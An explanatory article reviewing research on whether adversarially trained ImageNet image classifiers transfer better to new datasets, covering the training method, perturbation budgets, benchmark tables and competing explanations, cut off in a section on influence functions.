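# Do adversarially robust pretrained image models transfer better to new tasks?

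## Transfer learning and adversarial training: what is being compared

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one task (the source task) and then reusing it for another (the target task). In computer vision, the source task is usually classifying the photographs in ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Someone who wants to tell pet breeds apart may have only a few thousand labelled photographs. That is too few to train a large network well, so it helps to start from one that already classifies ImageNet. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested 16 networks on 12 smaller image datasets. Starting from ImageNet weights beat starting from random ones in 189 of the 192 combinations.

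In the ImageNet stage, ordinary training on unaltered photographs produces a standard model. Adversarial training, which slightly alters each photograph to make the network's error as large as possible, produces a robust model. Security researchers developed adversarial training as a defence, because tiny deliberate changes to a picture can make a standard model badly wrong. Robust models usually classify unaltered ImageNet photographs less accurately than standard models, so it is not obvious that they are worth reusing for tasks where nobody is attacking the model.

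### What carries over to the new task

Most of the experiments use ResNet-50, a widely used image network, or a close relative. ResNet-50 takes a 224×224 colour image, passes it through sixteen blocks of convolutional layers and condenses it into 2,048 numbers, called features. The final layer is linear. For each class, it multiplies the features by a set of weights and adds up the results, and the network predicts the class with the highest total. A linear layer can only draw flat boundaries between classes, so most of the separation has to happen in the earlier layers.

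Reusing the network involves replacing its final layer with a new one that starts with random weights and has one output per target class. Transfer methods differ in how much of the rest of the network they then update.

Fixed-feature transfer trains only the new layer. For a dataset of 37 pet breeds, that means training about 76,000 weights while more than 23 million stay frozen. This is the most direct test of the pretrained features, since training on the new task does not change the pretrained weights. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained the new layer for 150 passes through the target data. They froze the other weights but let the batch statistics (running averages that the network uses to rescale its internal signals) adjust to the target images. Kornblith and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression to the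 features, without random cropping or other augmentation.

Full-network transfer uses the pretrained weights as a starting point and updates all of them. This takes more computation than using fixed features but usually gives higher accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues found it more accurate in 179 of their 192 combinations. Full-network transfer also makes differences between pretrained models harder to see, because enough retraining can overwrite whatever was distinctive about them.

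Partial transfer lies between fixed-feature and full-network transfer. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, retrained the final layer together with the last 0, 1, 3 or 9 blocks of a ResNet-50. Retraining 0 blocks is fixed-feature transfer. Each block contains three convolutional layers, so the largest setting retrains more than half the network. Researchers often call both partial and full-network transfer "fine-tuning". All of these modes use adversarial training only on ImageNet and ordinary training on the target task.

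### The two training objectives

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss over the training set as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ is the network's weights, xᵢ is the i-th of n training images, yᵢ is its correct label, and L is the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

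Nothing in this objective controls how the network behaves just next to a training image. Salman and colleagues illustrate the result with a photograph of a pig that an ImageNet network classifies correctly. After a change too small to see, the same network labels it an airliner. The remedy that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard is to put the worst case inside the objective:

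minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The perturbation δᵢ is a set of changes to the pixel values of image i. The inner maximum finds the perturbation that raises the loss most while being no larger than ε, the perturbation budget. The outer minimum finds the weights that make the loss under these perturbations lowest. When ε is 0, the objective reduces to the ordinary one.

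There is no formula for the inner maximum, so training approximates it by a search called projected gradient descent. One training step, with size measured in the ℓ2 norm, goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images and set each perturbation δ to zero, or to a small random value.
2. Run the perturbed images through the network and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. It points in the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest.
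3. Move the perturbation a fixed distance α in that direction: δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖₂.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, project it back to the surface of the ε-ball by shrinking it: δ ← ε · δ/‖δ‖₂. Clip any pixel value that has left the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, leaving the weights alone.
6. Update the weights as in ordinary training, but on the perturbed images: θ ← θ − η · (batch average of the gradient of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) with respect to θ), where η is the learning rate.

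Salman and colleagues used three search steps, each of length 2ε/3. With ε = 3, each step has length 2, so two steps in the same direction would go past the edge of the ball, and the projection would cut the perturbation back to length 3. The third step can then move the perturbation along the edge. Three search steps require four forward and backward passes through the network for each batch, where ordinary training needs one, and the robust models that Utrera and colleagues transferred were trained with twenty search steps.

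Nobody can guarantee that the search finds the worst perturbation, but evidence from Mądry and colleagues suggests it comes close to the worst that gradient-based methods can find. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images from two datasets of small pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. Step 6 also relies on a theorem whose conditions deep networks do not meet, so the justification for the whole procedure is largely that it works in practice.

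### How large is ε?

The number means little unless the norm is also given. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value.

A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 3, spread evenly, changes each one by 3/√150,528, or about 0.0077. That is about 2 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is very hard to see. A budget of 0.01, spread the same way, changes each value by less than a hundredth of a level, which is too small for the file to record. But the perturbation does not have to be spread evenly. Its ℓ2 length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so changing nine values from 0 to 1 gives a length of 3. Each pixel has three values,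 so a budget of 3 also allows three black pixels to be turned white.

An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value, so a perturbation can't concentrate large changes in a few of them. With ε = 4/255, each value can change by at most 4 levels. If every value changes by that much, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 6.

Larger budgets cost accuracy on the source task. Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a range of ℓ2 budgets and measured its accuracy on unaltered images:

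| ℓ2 budget ε | Shift per value if spread evenly (levels out of 255) | ImageNet accuracy | Change from standard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 0 | 75.80% | – |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 74.78% | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 70.43% | −5.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 62.83% | −13.0 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 56.13% | −19.7 |

Below ε = 0.1, almost no accuracy is lost. At ε = 0.03 the network scores 75.76%, and two wider variants, WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4, do slightly better at ε = 0.01 than with no perturbation, though gaps of about a tenth of a point could easily be noise. The loss also depends on the network. At ε = 5, the small ResNet-18 loses 24 points, while WRN-50-4 loses 13. Accuracy also falls as the ℓ∞ budget grows, from 73.73% for ResNet-50 at 0.5/255 to 54.53% at 8/255.

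The term "robust model" covers very different networks. One trained at ε = 0.01 is almost as accurate as a standard model, and the perturbations it was trained on are too small for a person to notice. One trained at ε = 5 classifies about a quarter fewer ImageNet photographs correctly. In their transfer results, Salman and colleagues compared the standard model with whichever robust model did best on each target. They chose ε using one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, which guards against picking a lucky run. The best ε may still differ between targets, so a user has to try several values to find it.

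### The target tasks

Salman and colleagues transferred their models to twelve image classification datasets. These are the datasets Kornblith and colleagues used, except that Caltech-256 replaces PASCAL VOC 2007. Four contain everyday objects and animals. Six are fine-grained, meaning that their classes are all varieties of one kind of thing. Of the last two, one contains textures and the other scenes.

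The descriptions in *Top-Tuning* (2022) and *Towards Efficient and Data Agnostic Image Classification Training Pipeline for Embedded Systems* (2021) show that the original images vary widely in size. The largest are the aircraft photographs that Maji, Rahtu and colleagues collected from hobbyist plane spotters for *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* (2013). Among the datasets whose image sizes are known, Stanford Cars has the next largest images, with an average width of 700 pixels according to *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024).

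| Content | Dataset | Classes | Training images | Original image size (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 32×32 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 32×32 |
| | Caltech-101 | 101 | 3,030 | about 200–300 per side |
| | Caltech-256 | 257 | 15,420 | varies |
| Fine-grained | FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 6,667 | 1–2 million in total |
| | Stanford Cars | 196 | 8,144 | average width 700 |
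| | Birdsnap (birds) | 500 | 32,677 | varies |
| | Food-101 | 101 | 75,750 | longest side at most 512 |
| | Oxford 102 Flowers | 102 | 2,040 | at least 500 per side |
| | Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 3,680 | average 383×431 |
| Textures | Describable Textures (DTD) | 47 | 3,760 | 300×300 to 640×640 |
| Scenes | SUN397 | 397 | 19,850 | at least 200×200 |

The score for seven of the datasets is accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly. For Aircraft, Flowers, Pets and the two Caltech datasets, the score is the average of the accuracies within each class, so each class counts equally regardless of how many test images it has.

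The network needs a 224×224 input, so at test time Salman and colleagues rescaled each picture until its shorter side was 256 pixels and cut out the centre. This enlarges a CIFAR image eightfold in each direction, turning each original pixel into a patch of roughly 8×8 without adding detail. An aircraft photograph loses most of its pixels, even though the details that separate aircraft classes may be very small. Maji and colleagues note that variants of the same Boeing airliner differ mainly in length, and that counting the windows may be the best way to tell them apart. Their 2013 classifier, which predates the use of deep networks on this dataset, recognised 94% of Eurofighter Typhoons and 6% of Boeing 737-300s. A dataset's granularity is how fine the details are that separate its classes.

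Utrera and colleagues used a different, narrower set of target datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four collections of small images of digits, Japanese characters and clothing. All six have a lower resolution than ImageNet, so the researchers had to enlarge every image before feeding it to the network.

### Why the answer was not obvious

Salman and colleagues recount that by 2019, researchers could roughly reconstruct an image from a robust model's features alone, but not from a standard model's. Researchers had also found that a robust model's gradients look meaningful to people when displayed as pictures.

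Those properties are attractive, but neither is a measure of accuracy on a new task. Kornblith et al. had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to be more accurate after transfer, which suggests that a model that loses 13 points on ImageNet should be a poor starting point. But in 2020, Salman et al. and Utrera et al. reported that robust models often transfer better. Their results leave open when a network that is worse at its source task does better on a new one, and whether robustness is the reason.

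## The view that source accuracy decides transfer

The simplest account of transfer is that networks that are more accurate on their source task will be more useful on other tasks. This is plausible because a network has to learn features that distinguish fur from feathers and one breed of dog from another to classify ImageNet photographs. A network that makes fewer mistakes has presumably learned more of these distinctions, and a new task can reuse them. Some new tasks even cover many of the same categories as ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues note that most of the cat and dog breeds in the Pets dataset are also ImageNet classes, and that ImageNet has 59 classes of birds.

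### The evidence from sixteen networks

The best evidence for this view comes from the same study. Kornblith and colleagues compared the ImageNet accuracy of 16 networks, which ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%, with each network's average accuracy across the 12 target datasets. A one-point gain means more on a dataset where networks already score 95% than on one where they score 50%, so the researchers converted each accuracy p to log odds, log(p/(1−p)), before averaging. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% counts the same as going from 90% to 93.1%, because both multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.5.

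The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy was 0.99 for fixed-feature transfer and 0.96 for full-network transfer, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For the same architectures trained on the target datasets from random weights, the correlation was only 0.55. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from the pretrained weights, not just the architecture. Fine-tuning a better ImageNet network, with larger input images where earlier work had used them, beat the best published results on six of the 12 datasets.

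But the correlation is for averages, and the paper reports individual datasets that depart from it. With fixed features, ResNet-50 scores 58.5% on Aircraft and ResNet-152 scores 56.9%, although ResNet-152 is 2.4 points more accurate on ImageNet. On Aircraft and Cars, pretraining hardly improves accuracy if the whole network is retrained. The best network reached 88.8% on Aircraft starting from random weights and 89.0% starting from ImageNet weights.

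The most serious exception is that the correlation depends on how the networks were trained. The correlation of 0.99 comes from networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained themselves, all with the same settings. When they used publicly available versions, the fixed-feature correlation fell to 0.37, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They traced the drop to four training choices, including label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) and dropout (randomly switching off features during training). These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but their effect on fixed-feature transfer was about as large as the gap between the best and worst networks in the study. They affected full-network transfer much less.

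Adversarial training changes the training procedure much more than label smoothing does, so a correlation among identically trained networks may not extend to robust models. Still, if source accuracy determines how well a model transfers, a ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 should transfer worse than all 16 networks, because it is less accurate on ImageNet than any of them.

### An early result that fits the prediction

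Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) mainly studied whether robustness survives transfer, but the clean-image accuracies they reported in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* match what this view predicts. They compared two ImageNet ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255, by retraining only the last layer on CIFAR images enlarged to 224×224. The robust model, which scored 59.05% on ImageNet, was less accurate than the standard model by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 points on CIFAR-100. Robust models also did worse when CIFAR was the source task. For example, the standard model reached 83.05% when transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, while the robust one reached 72.05%.

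Utrera and colleagues replied that the result reverses with a different constraint, an ℓ2 budget of 3. Using the full CIFAR training sets, their robust model beat the standard one by 95.86% to 95.36% on CIFAR-10 and by 79.24% to 78.49% on CIFAR-100, despite being 18 points worse on ImageNet. These margins are small and come from single training runs. They also retrained the last three blocks as well as the final layer, so the constraint wasn't the only change. The ℓ2 norm can't be the whole explanation either, because their ℓ∞ model with a budget of 4/255 also beat the standard model on both datasets, though the one with a budget of 8/255 lost on both.

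Salman and colleagues provide a closer comparison, with ℓ∞ budgets on either side of 5/255 and only the last layer retrained. Here the robust models win easily. Setting the studies side by side shows that they disagree about the standard model even more than about the robust one:

| Fixed-feature transfer, ResNet-50 | Standard: CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Robust: CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues | 91.8% / 76.0% | – |
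| Shafahi and colleagues (ℓ∞, 5/255) | 90.49% / 72.84% | 88.33% / 68.88% |
| Salman and colleagues (ℓ∞, 4/255) | 78.16% / 55.57% | 93.35% / 77.17% |

The standard model scores 12 to 20 points lower in the last row than in the other two. The studies differ in how they cropped the images, fitted the last layer and trained the source models, so it is hard to say what causes the gap. If the standard model had done as well as it did for Kornblith and colleagues, the robust model's lead would shrink from 15 points to under 2 on CIFAR-10, and from 22 points to just over 1 on CIFAR-100. Even that small lead would contradict the accuracy view, under which a model with much lower source accuracy should transfer worse. But much of the very large fixed-feature gain on CIFAR probably comes from a weak baseline.

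Low source accuracy also does not explain why the robust model did so poorly for Shafahi and colleagues. At a budget of 8/255, the robust ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues is even less accurate on ImageNet than that model, at 54.53%, but still reaches 93.68% on CIFAR-10.

Full-network transfer offers a fairer test because it mostly avoids the baseline problem. The standard ResNet-50 scores 97.2% on CIFAR-10 in Salman and colleagues' paper and 96.8% in Kornblith and colleagues' paper.

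### Comparing networks at the same level of robustness

Salman and colleagues suggested that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but that adversarial training increases robustness while lowering accuracy. If so, accuracy should still predict transfer among equally robust networks. To check this, they trained six architectures on ImageNet twice, once normally and once adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and then fine-tuned all layers of every network on seven target datasets. The architectures were DenseNet-161, ResNeXt50, VGG16, MobileNet-v2, ShuffleNet and MNASNet. Their ImageNet accuracies ranged from 60.97% to 77.37% for the standard versions and from 41.03% to 66.12% for the robust ones.

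In the table below, R² is the share of variation in target accuracy that a linear fit to ImageNet accuracy accounts for. The last two columns compare each robust network with the standard network of the same architecture.

| Target | R², standard | R², ε = 3 | Architectures where robust wins | Median change with ε = 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 6 of 6 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 6 of 6 | +2.1 |
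| Caltech-101 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1 of 6 | −1.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 of 6 | −3.7 |
| Cars | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0 of 6 | −1.2 |
| Flowers | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0 of 6 | −2.5 |
| Pets | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0 of 6 | −4.4 |

Within each group, more accurate networks generally transfer better. On CIFAR-10, an extra point of ImageNet accuracy is associated with about 0.12 points of target accuracy among the standard networks and 0.10 among the robust ones. The fit is tighter for the robust networks on only three of the seven datasets, although Salman and colleagues emphasise the tighter fit. With six networks per group, one network can change R² a lot. The low values on Flowers are due to MNASNet, which scores 72.06% there in its standard version and 26.98% in its robust version. Without it, R² on Flowers rises to 0.86 for the standard networks and 0.88 for the robust ones.

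The rule that higher ImageNet accuracy means better transfer does not hold between robust and standard networks. Each robust network is at least 11 points less accurate on ImageNet than its standard counterpart but more accurate on both CIFAR datasets. When all 12 networks are pooled, the R² between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 accuracy falls to about 0.13.

The other five datasets fit the accuracy view better, since the robust networks nearly always do worse than the standard ones, but the gap is smaller than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest. Among standard networks, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy goes with about 0.73 more points on Caltech-256. Adversarial training lowers these architectures' ImageNet accuracy by 11 to 21 points, which should lower their Caltech-256 accuracy by roughly 8 to 16 points. The actual drops are between 2 and 7 points, so something about the robust networks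 makes up for more than half of the expected loss.

Comparing a robust and a standard network with the same ImageNet accuracy can't separate the effect of robustness from the effect of architecture, because a robust model usually needs a stronger architecture to reach the same accuracy. For example, the robust DenseNet-161 (66.12%) and the standard MobileNet-v2 (65.26%) have similar ImageNet accuracy, and the robust network transfers better to six of the seven datasets, by almost 8 points on Caltech-256, but it is also a much larger network. Comparing the robust and standard versions of a single architecture avoids this problem, so the robust models' wins on CIFAR and losses elsewhere are more reliable evidence.

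ImageNet accuracy is a reasonable guide for choosing between two networks trained at the same perturbation budget, but not for choosing the budget itself. The same researchers found that budgets much smaller than ε = 3 suit most of these datasets better, so the losses at ε = 3 don't show that standard models are best for Pets or Flowers.

### Does ImageNet accuracy still predict transfer?

These experiments used convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labels. Many current image models are transformers trained on far larger image collections, often paired with text. Research from 2025 suggests that a single ranking still works fairly well among similar networks, but much less well across models trained in different ways.

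Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, tested scores that use the target data to predict which pretrained model will do best after fine-tuning. They used 11 older ImageNet networks, mostly ResNets and DenseNets. A fixed ranking of the networks, the same whatever the target data, did better than any of these scores. Its agreement with the true order averaged 0.91 across six datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect and the top models count most, compared with 0.57 for the best score. The researchers seem to have drawn up the ranking with the usual winners in mind, which somewhat inflates its result. The ranking is based on network size and family, not ImageNet accuracy. For example, Inception v3 is ninth, four places below ResNet-50, although Kornblith and colleagues found Inception v3 more accurate on ImageNet.

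ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer less well across a more varied set of models. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 recent pretrained models, with their features frozen, on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying species in camera-trap photographs and recognising individual beluga whales. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the models' average scores, compared with 97% in the fixed-feature experiments of Kornblith and colleagues. The rank correlation was 0.55 overall and 0.42 among models above 75% on ImageNet, though the latter has a wide margin of error (0.15 to 0.65). Stevens estimates that when two models from this upper group are compared, the one with the higher ImageNet score is the worse choice about 30% of the time. The true share is probably a little higher, because the estimate uses a formula meant for a different rank correlation, which usually gives lower values.

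Models with the same ImageNet accuracy can perform differently on other tasks. DINOv2, trained on images without labels, and AIMv2, trained on images and text, both score 86.7% on ImageNet, but DINOv2 averages 41.7 on the ecology tasks and AIMv2 averages 36.9.

The tasks may be part of the reason, since micrographs and camera-trap images look little like ImageNet photographs. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) cites a similar 2019 finding by Raghu and colleagues that smaller, simpler networks could outperform leading ImageNet models on certain medical images. But the 46 models also differ in their training data and objectives, and differences in training alone can weaken the correlation, as they did among the public checkpoints of 2018. The ecology results don't separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of training, and neither 2025 study included adversarially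 trained models.

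## The view that robustness gives better features

A robust model can do worse on ImageNet and better on CIFAR-10, so ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure everything that matters about a network's features. Salman and colleagues suggested that adversarial training improves the features, and that this often outweighs the lost accuracy. The main evidence is their comparison on the twelve target datasets. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the features would be better, but these have much less support than the result.

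### The result on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4 on ImageNet, once normally and once at each of nine ℓ2 budgets between 0.01 and 5. (They mention using fewer budgets for WRN-50-4, but their detailed results include all nine.) They transferred the models to every dataset, both with fixed features and with full-network transfer. For each dataset they picked the best standard model and the best robust model, whatever the architecture, and averaged the accuracy of each over ten runs:

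| Dataset | Fixed features: robust | Standard | Gain | Full network: robust | Standard | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 60.08% | +21.08 | 89.22% | 86.20% | +3.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 81.29% | +14.21 | 98.70% | 97.72% | +0.98 |
| Cars | 51.35% | 44.54% | +6.81 | 91.37% | 91.37% | 0.00 |
| Aircraft | 44.24% | 38.52% | +5.72 | 86.26% | 86.19% | +0.07 |
| Food-101 | 69.32% | 65.73% | +3.59 | 89.10% | 88.61% | +0.49 |
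| SUN397 | 58.80% | 56.02% | +2.78 | 64.97% | 63.90% | +1.07 |
| Caltech-101 | 92.54% | 90.01% | +2.53 | 95.67% | 94.85% | +0.82 |
| Birdsnap | 50.75% | 48.40% | +2.35 | 76.41% | 75.90% | +0.51 |
| Caltech-256 | 85.16% | 82.87% | +2.29 | 87.92% | 86.54% | +1.38 |
| Flowers | 92.05% | 91.83% | +0.22 | 96.94% | 97.13% | −0.19 |
| Pets | 92.08% | 91.92% | +0.16 | 94.36% | 94.43% | −0.07 |
| DTD | 70.38% | 70.32% | +0.06 | 77.05% | 76.11% | +0.94 |
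| Average | 73.61% | 68.46% | +5.15 | 87.33% | 86.58% | +0.75 |

With fixed features, the best robust model beats the standard models on all twelve datasets, by 5.2 points on average. Much of this gain comes from the two CIFAR datasets, where the standard models score far lower than those of Kornblith and colleagues. The average gain on the other ten is 2.7 points, and Flowers, Pets and DTD are effectively ties.

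Retraining the whole network cuts the average gain to 0.75 points. The robust model's lead is statistically significant on the eight datasets where it is about half a point or more. There is no real difference between the two models on Aircraft and Cars, and the standard model is very slightly ahead on Flowers and Pets. One conference reviewer of the paper by Salman and colleagues called the improvement marginal, which is fair for several datasets. But a small gain in accuracy can remove a large share of the remaining errors. On CIFAR-10, for example, the error rate falls from 2.28% to 1.30%, a 43% reduction.

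### How fair is the comparison?

For each dataset, the best standard model was chosen from eight settings (four networks and two learning rates), while the best robust model was chosen from up to 72, because there were also nine budgets to choose from. This favors the robust models, since the highest of 72 noisy scores will tend to be higher than the highest of eight even if the budget makes no difference.

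The separate random seeds for choosing ε and measuring accuracy guard against this. In the conference version of their paper, Salman and colleagues reported the highest average over three runs, without fresh seeds. The average gains were 5.1 points with fixed features and 0.8 points with full retraining, almost the same as in the later version. Lucky runs therefore explain very little of the overall result, although they do affect close comparisons. With full retraining on Pets, for example, the robust model was ahead by 0.33 points in the conference version and behind by 0.07 in the later one.

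Repeating the runs with new seeds doesn't help if the chosen ε happens to suit the test images, because every run uses the same images. For each dataset, the paper lists training and test images but mentions no separate validation images, so the researchers seem to have chosen ε by its accuracy on the test set. Their significance tests also account only for variation between runs. On DTD, which has 1,880 test images, an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about one point, roughly the size of the robust model's lead with full retraining. The uncertainty about the lead itself is probably smaller, since both models classify the same images. These problems could account for some of the gains below one point, but not for gains of 14 or 21 points.

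A bigger concern is that the best robust model and the best standard model usually have different architectures. In the fixed-feature results for individual networks, the best robust model is a WRN-50-4 on all twelve datasets, while the best standard model is a WRN-50-4 on only two. Excluding CIFAR, the average gain from the best budget over the same network's standard version is 0.8 points for ResNet-18, 1.4 for ResNet-50, 0.6 for WRN-50-2 and 3.8 for WRN-50-4. Even these figures slightly favor the robust models, because each uses the best of nine budgets.

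Most of WRN-50-4's advantage is already present at ε = 0.01. Training with that budget raises its fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.7% to 72.9%, but changes the other three networks' accuracy by about two points or less. It seems unlikely that such tiny perturbations would have so large an effect in only one network. The standard WRN-50-4 may instead have been unusually poor. The paper gives a single ImageNet accuracy for each network and budget, which suggests that the ten runs repeated only the transfer step. If so, an unlucky ImageNet training run would have affected all ten.

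These details also reduce the conflict with the accuracy view. On nine of the twelve datasets, the best robust model with fixed features has an ε of 0.05 or less, and WRN-50-4 loses almost no ImageNet accuracy at those values. The loss is large, about eight points, only for the models that do best on the CIFAR datasets. The large CIFAR gains are therefore the clearest evidence that a less accurate model can have more useful features.

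### Features closer to human perception

Salman and colleagues take their main explanation from a 2019 proposal by Logan Engstrom and colleagues. Adversarial training penalises a network for reacting to changes in a photograph that are too small for people to notice, so the network has to rely on patterns that people can also see. Engstrom and colleagues call robustness a prior, meaning that the training procedure favours some kinds of features over others before the network has seen any data from the new task.

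Utrera and colleagues add a reason this might help with transfer. ImageNet photographs contain subtle patterns that predict the correct label but look meaningless to a person, and some of these may be peculiar to ImageNet. Using them makes a standard model more accurate as long as it is tested on ImageNet. Adversarial training stops the model from relying on the patterns that a small perturbation can disrupt, which lowers ImageNet accuracy but leaves features that are more likely to work elsewhere.

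This view would explain why source accuracy and transfer accuracy can move in opposite directions, but the evidence for it is indirect and consists mostly of pictures. Researchers make these by adjusting an arbitrary image until a chosen feature responds strongly. For robust models, the result often contains recognisable strokes, outlines and animal patterns, while for standard models it looks more like coloured noise. Utrera and colleagues report that these recognisable features persist after transfer to CIFAR-10. However, they made the pictures with models in which they had retrained only the final layer, so the features could not have changed much.

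The best budgets are also a problem for this explanation. People ignore perturbations with an ε of 0.05, but also ones many times larger. If the gain came from matching human perception, training on the larger ones should help more. It does on CIFAR, but it makes transfer worse on most of the other datasets. No experiment here makes a network's features more human-like while keeping the rest of its training fixed, so human-like features may cause better transfer or may just be another result of adversarial training. In *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, Microsoft's blog post about the twelve-dataset study, the research team writes that the cause "remains an open question".

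### Texture and shape

A more specific version of the idea is that robust models rely less on texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by their texture, while people use shape. The networks often classified an image of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. If textures vary more than shapes from one dataset to another, a network that relies on shape should transfer better.

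Utrera and colleagues tested this with Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which an image-processing network has replaced the original textures with unrelated ones. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained with perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 3. Without retraining, the robust model classified 20.1% of the stylized images correctly and the standard model 11.4%. After retraining on stylized images, the robust model reached 64.2% and the standard model 36.1%. The paper is inconsistent about whether this retraining changed only the final layer or the last three blocks as well. The robust model started from a much lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the difference before retraining is larger in relative terms. It kept about 35% of that accuracy on the stylized images, compared with 15% for the standard model.

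They also damaged the textures in Caltech-101 in two other ways and retrained the last three blocks. When they shrank the images to 32×32 pixels, the robust model scored 83.7% and the standard model 79.1%. When they filtered out the finest detail, the scores were 85.3% and 80.7%. The comparison has no score for the original images, but on those images Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 at the same budget was 1.5 points behind the standard one with fixed features. The loss of detail therefore probably did favour the robust model. But shrinking and filtering remove fine outlines as well as texture, so these tests can't show that texture is what matters.

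If relying less on texture were the main cause of better transfer, a network trained directly to ignore texture should transfer at least as well as a robust one. Salman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet and found that the robust models transferred better on every dataset they tried. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that relying less on texture is the whole explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the network trained on stylized images had never seen an ordinary photograph, which is itself a handicap. A reviewer pointed out that Geirhos and colleagues had also trained networks on a mixture of stylized and ordinary images, which would have been a fairer comparison.

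The link is also weak in the other direction, since learning to ignore texture does not by itself make a network robust. Utrera and colleagues attacked three ResNet-50s trained without adversarial examples, using small perturbations (an ε of 3/16). The network trained on ordinary ImageNet classified 34.7% of the perturbed photographs correctly, compared with 25.5% for the one trained only on stylized images and 38.5% for the one trained on both.

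Recent work questions whether standard networks depend on texture in the first place. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the original experiment forced networks to choose between two cues and spread the texture cue over the whole image, including the background. They instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy was left:

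| Information removed | How | Accuracy a standard ResNet-50 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Smoothing that preserves edges | 80% |
| Overall shape | Shuffling a 3×3 grid of patches | 83% |
| Local shape | Shuffling a 6×6 grid of patches | 28% |

The network depends mostly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts, and much less on texture. Human participants kept 76% of their accuracy without local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, so training can greatly reduce this dependence without being adversarial. The researchers found that networks trained on satellite images rely more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that ignoring texture could hurt transfer to some tasks. They list no adversarially trained networks, so their results challenge the premise of the texture explanation but don't test the explanation directly.

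Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also criticise the original experiment. They show that images combining the shape of one object with the texture of another are often hard to interpret. When convolutional networks classified these images using all the ImageNet classes, they identified the intended shape in only 4% and the intended texture in 21%. The usual measure of shape bias doesn't indicate how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can also rise just because it has become worse at recognising textures.

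Kim and colleagues measured the use of shape and texture separately, with a new set of 6,000 images that each show only one of the two cues. On these images, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average. The robust model's lead on Stylized ImageNet doesn't separate the two cues. The model may be better at recognising shapes, or it may just be less affected by misleading textures, which would help little on most target tasks because they don't have such textures. On the evidence so far, lower sensitivity to texture accompanies better transfer but explains at most part of it.

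### Influential training images

Utrera and colleagues also looked at which training images shape a network's predictions after transfer. They used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a given test image would change if one training image counted slightly more during training. Retraining the network for every training image would be far too slow, so the method uses an approximation:

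influence = −∇L(x_train)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x_test)

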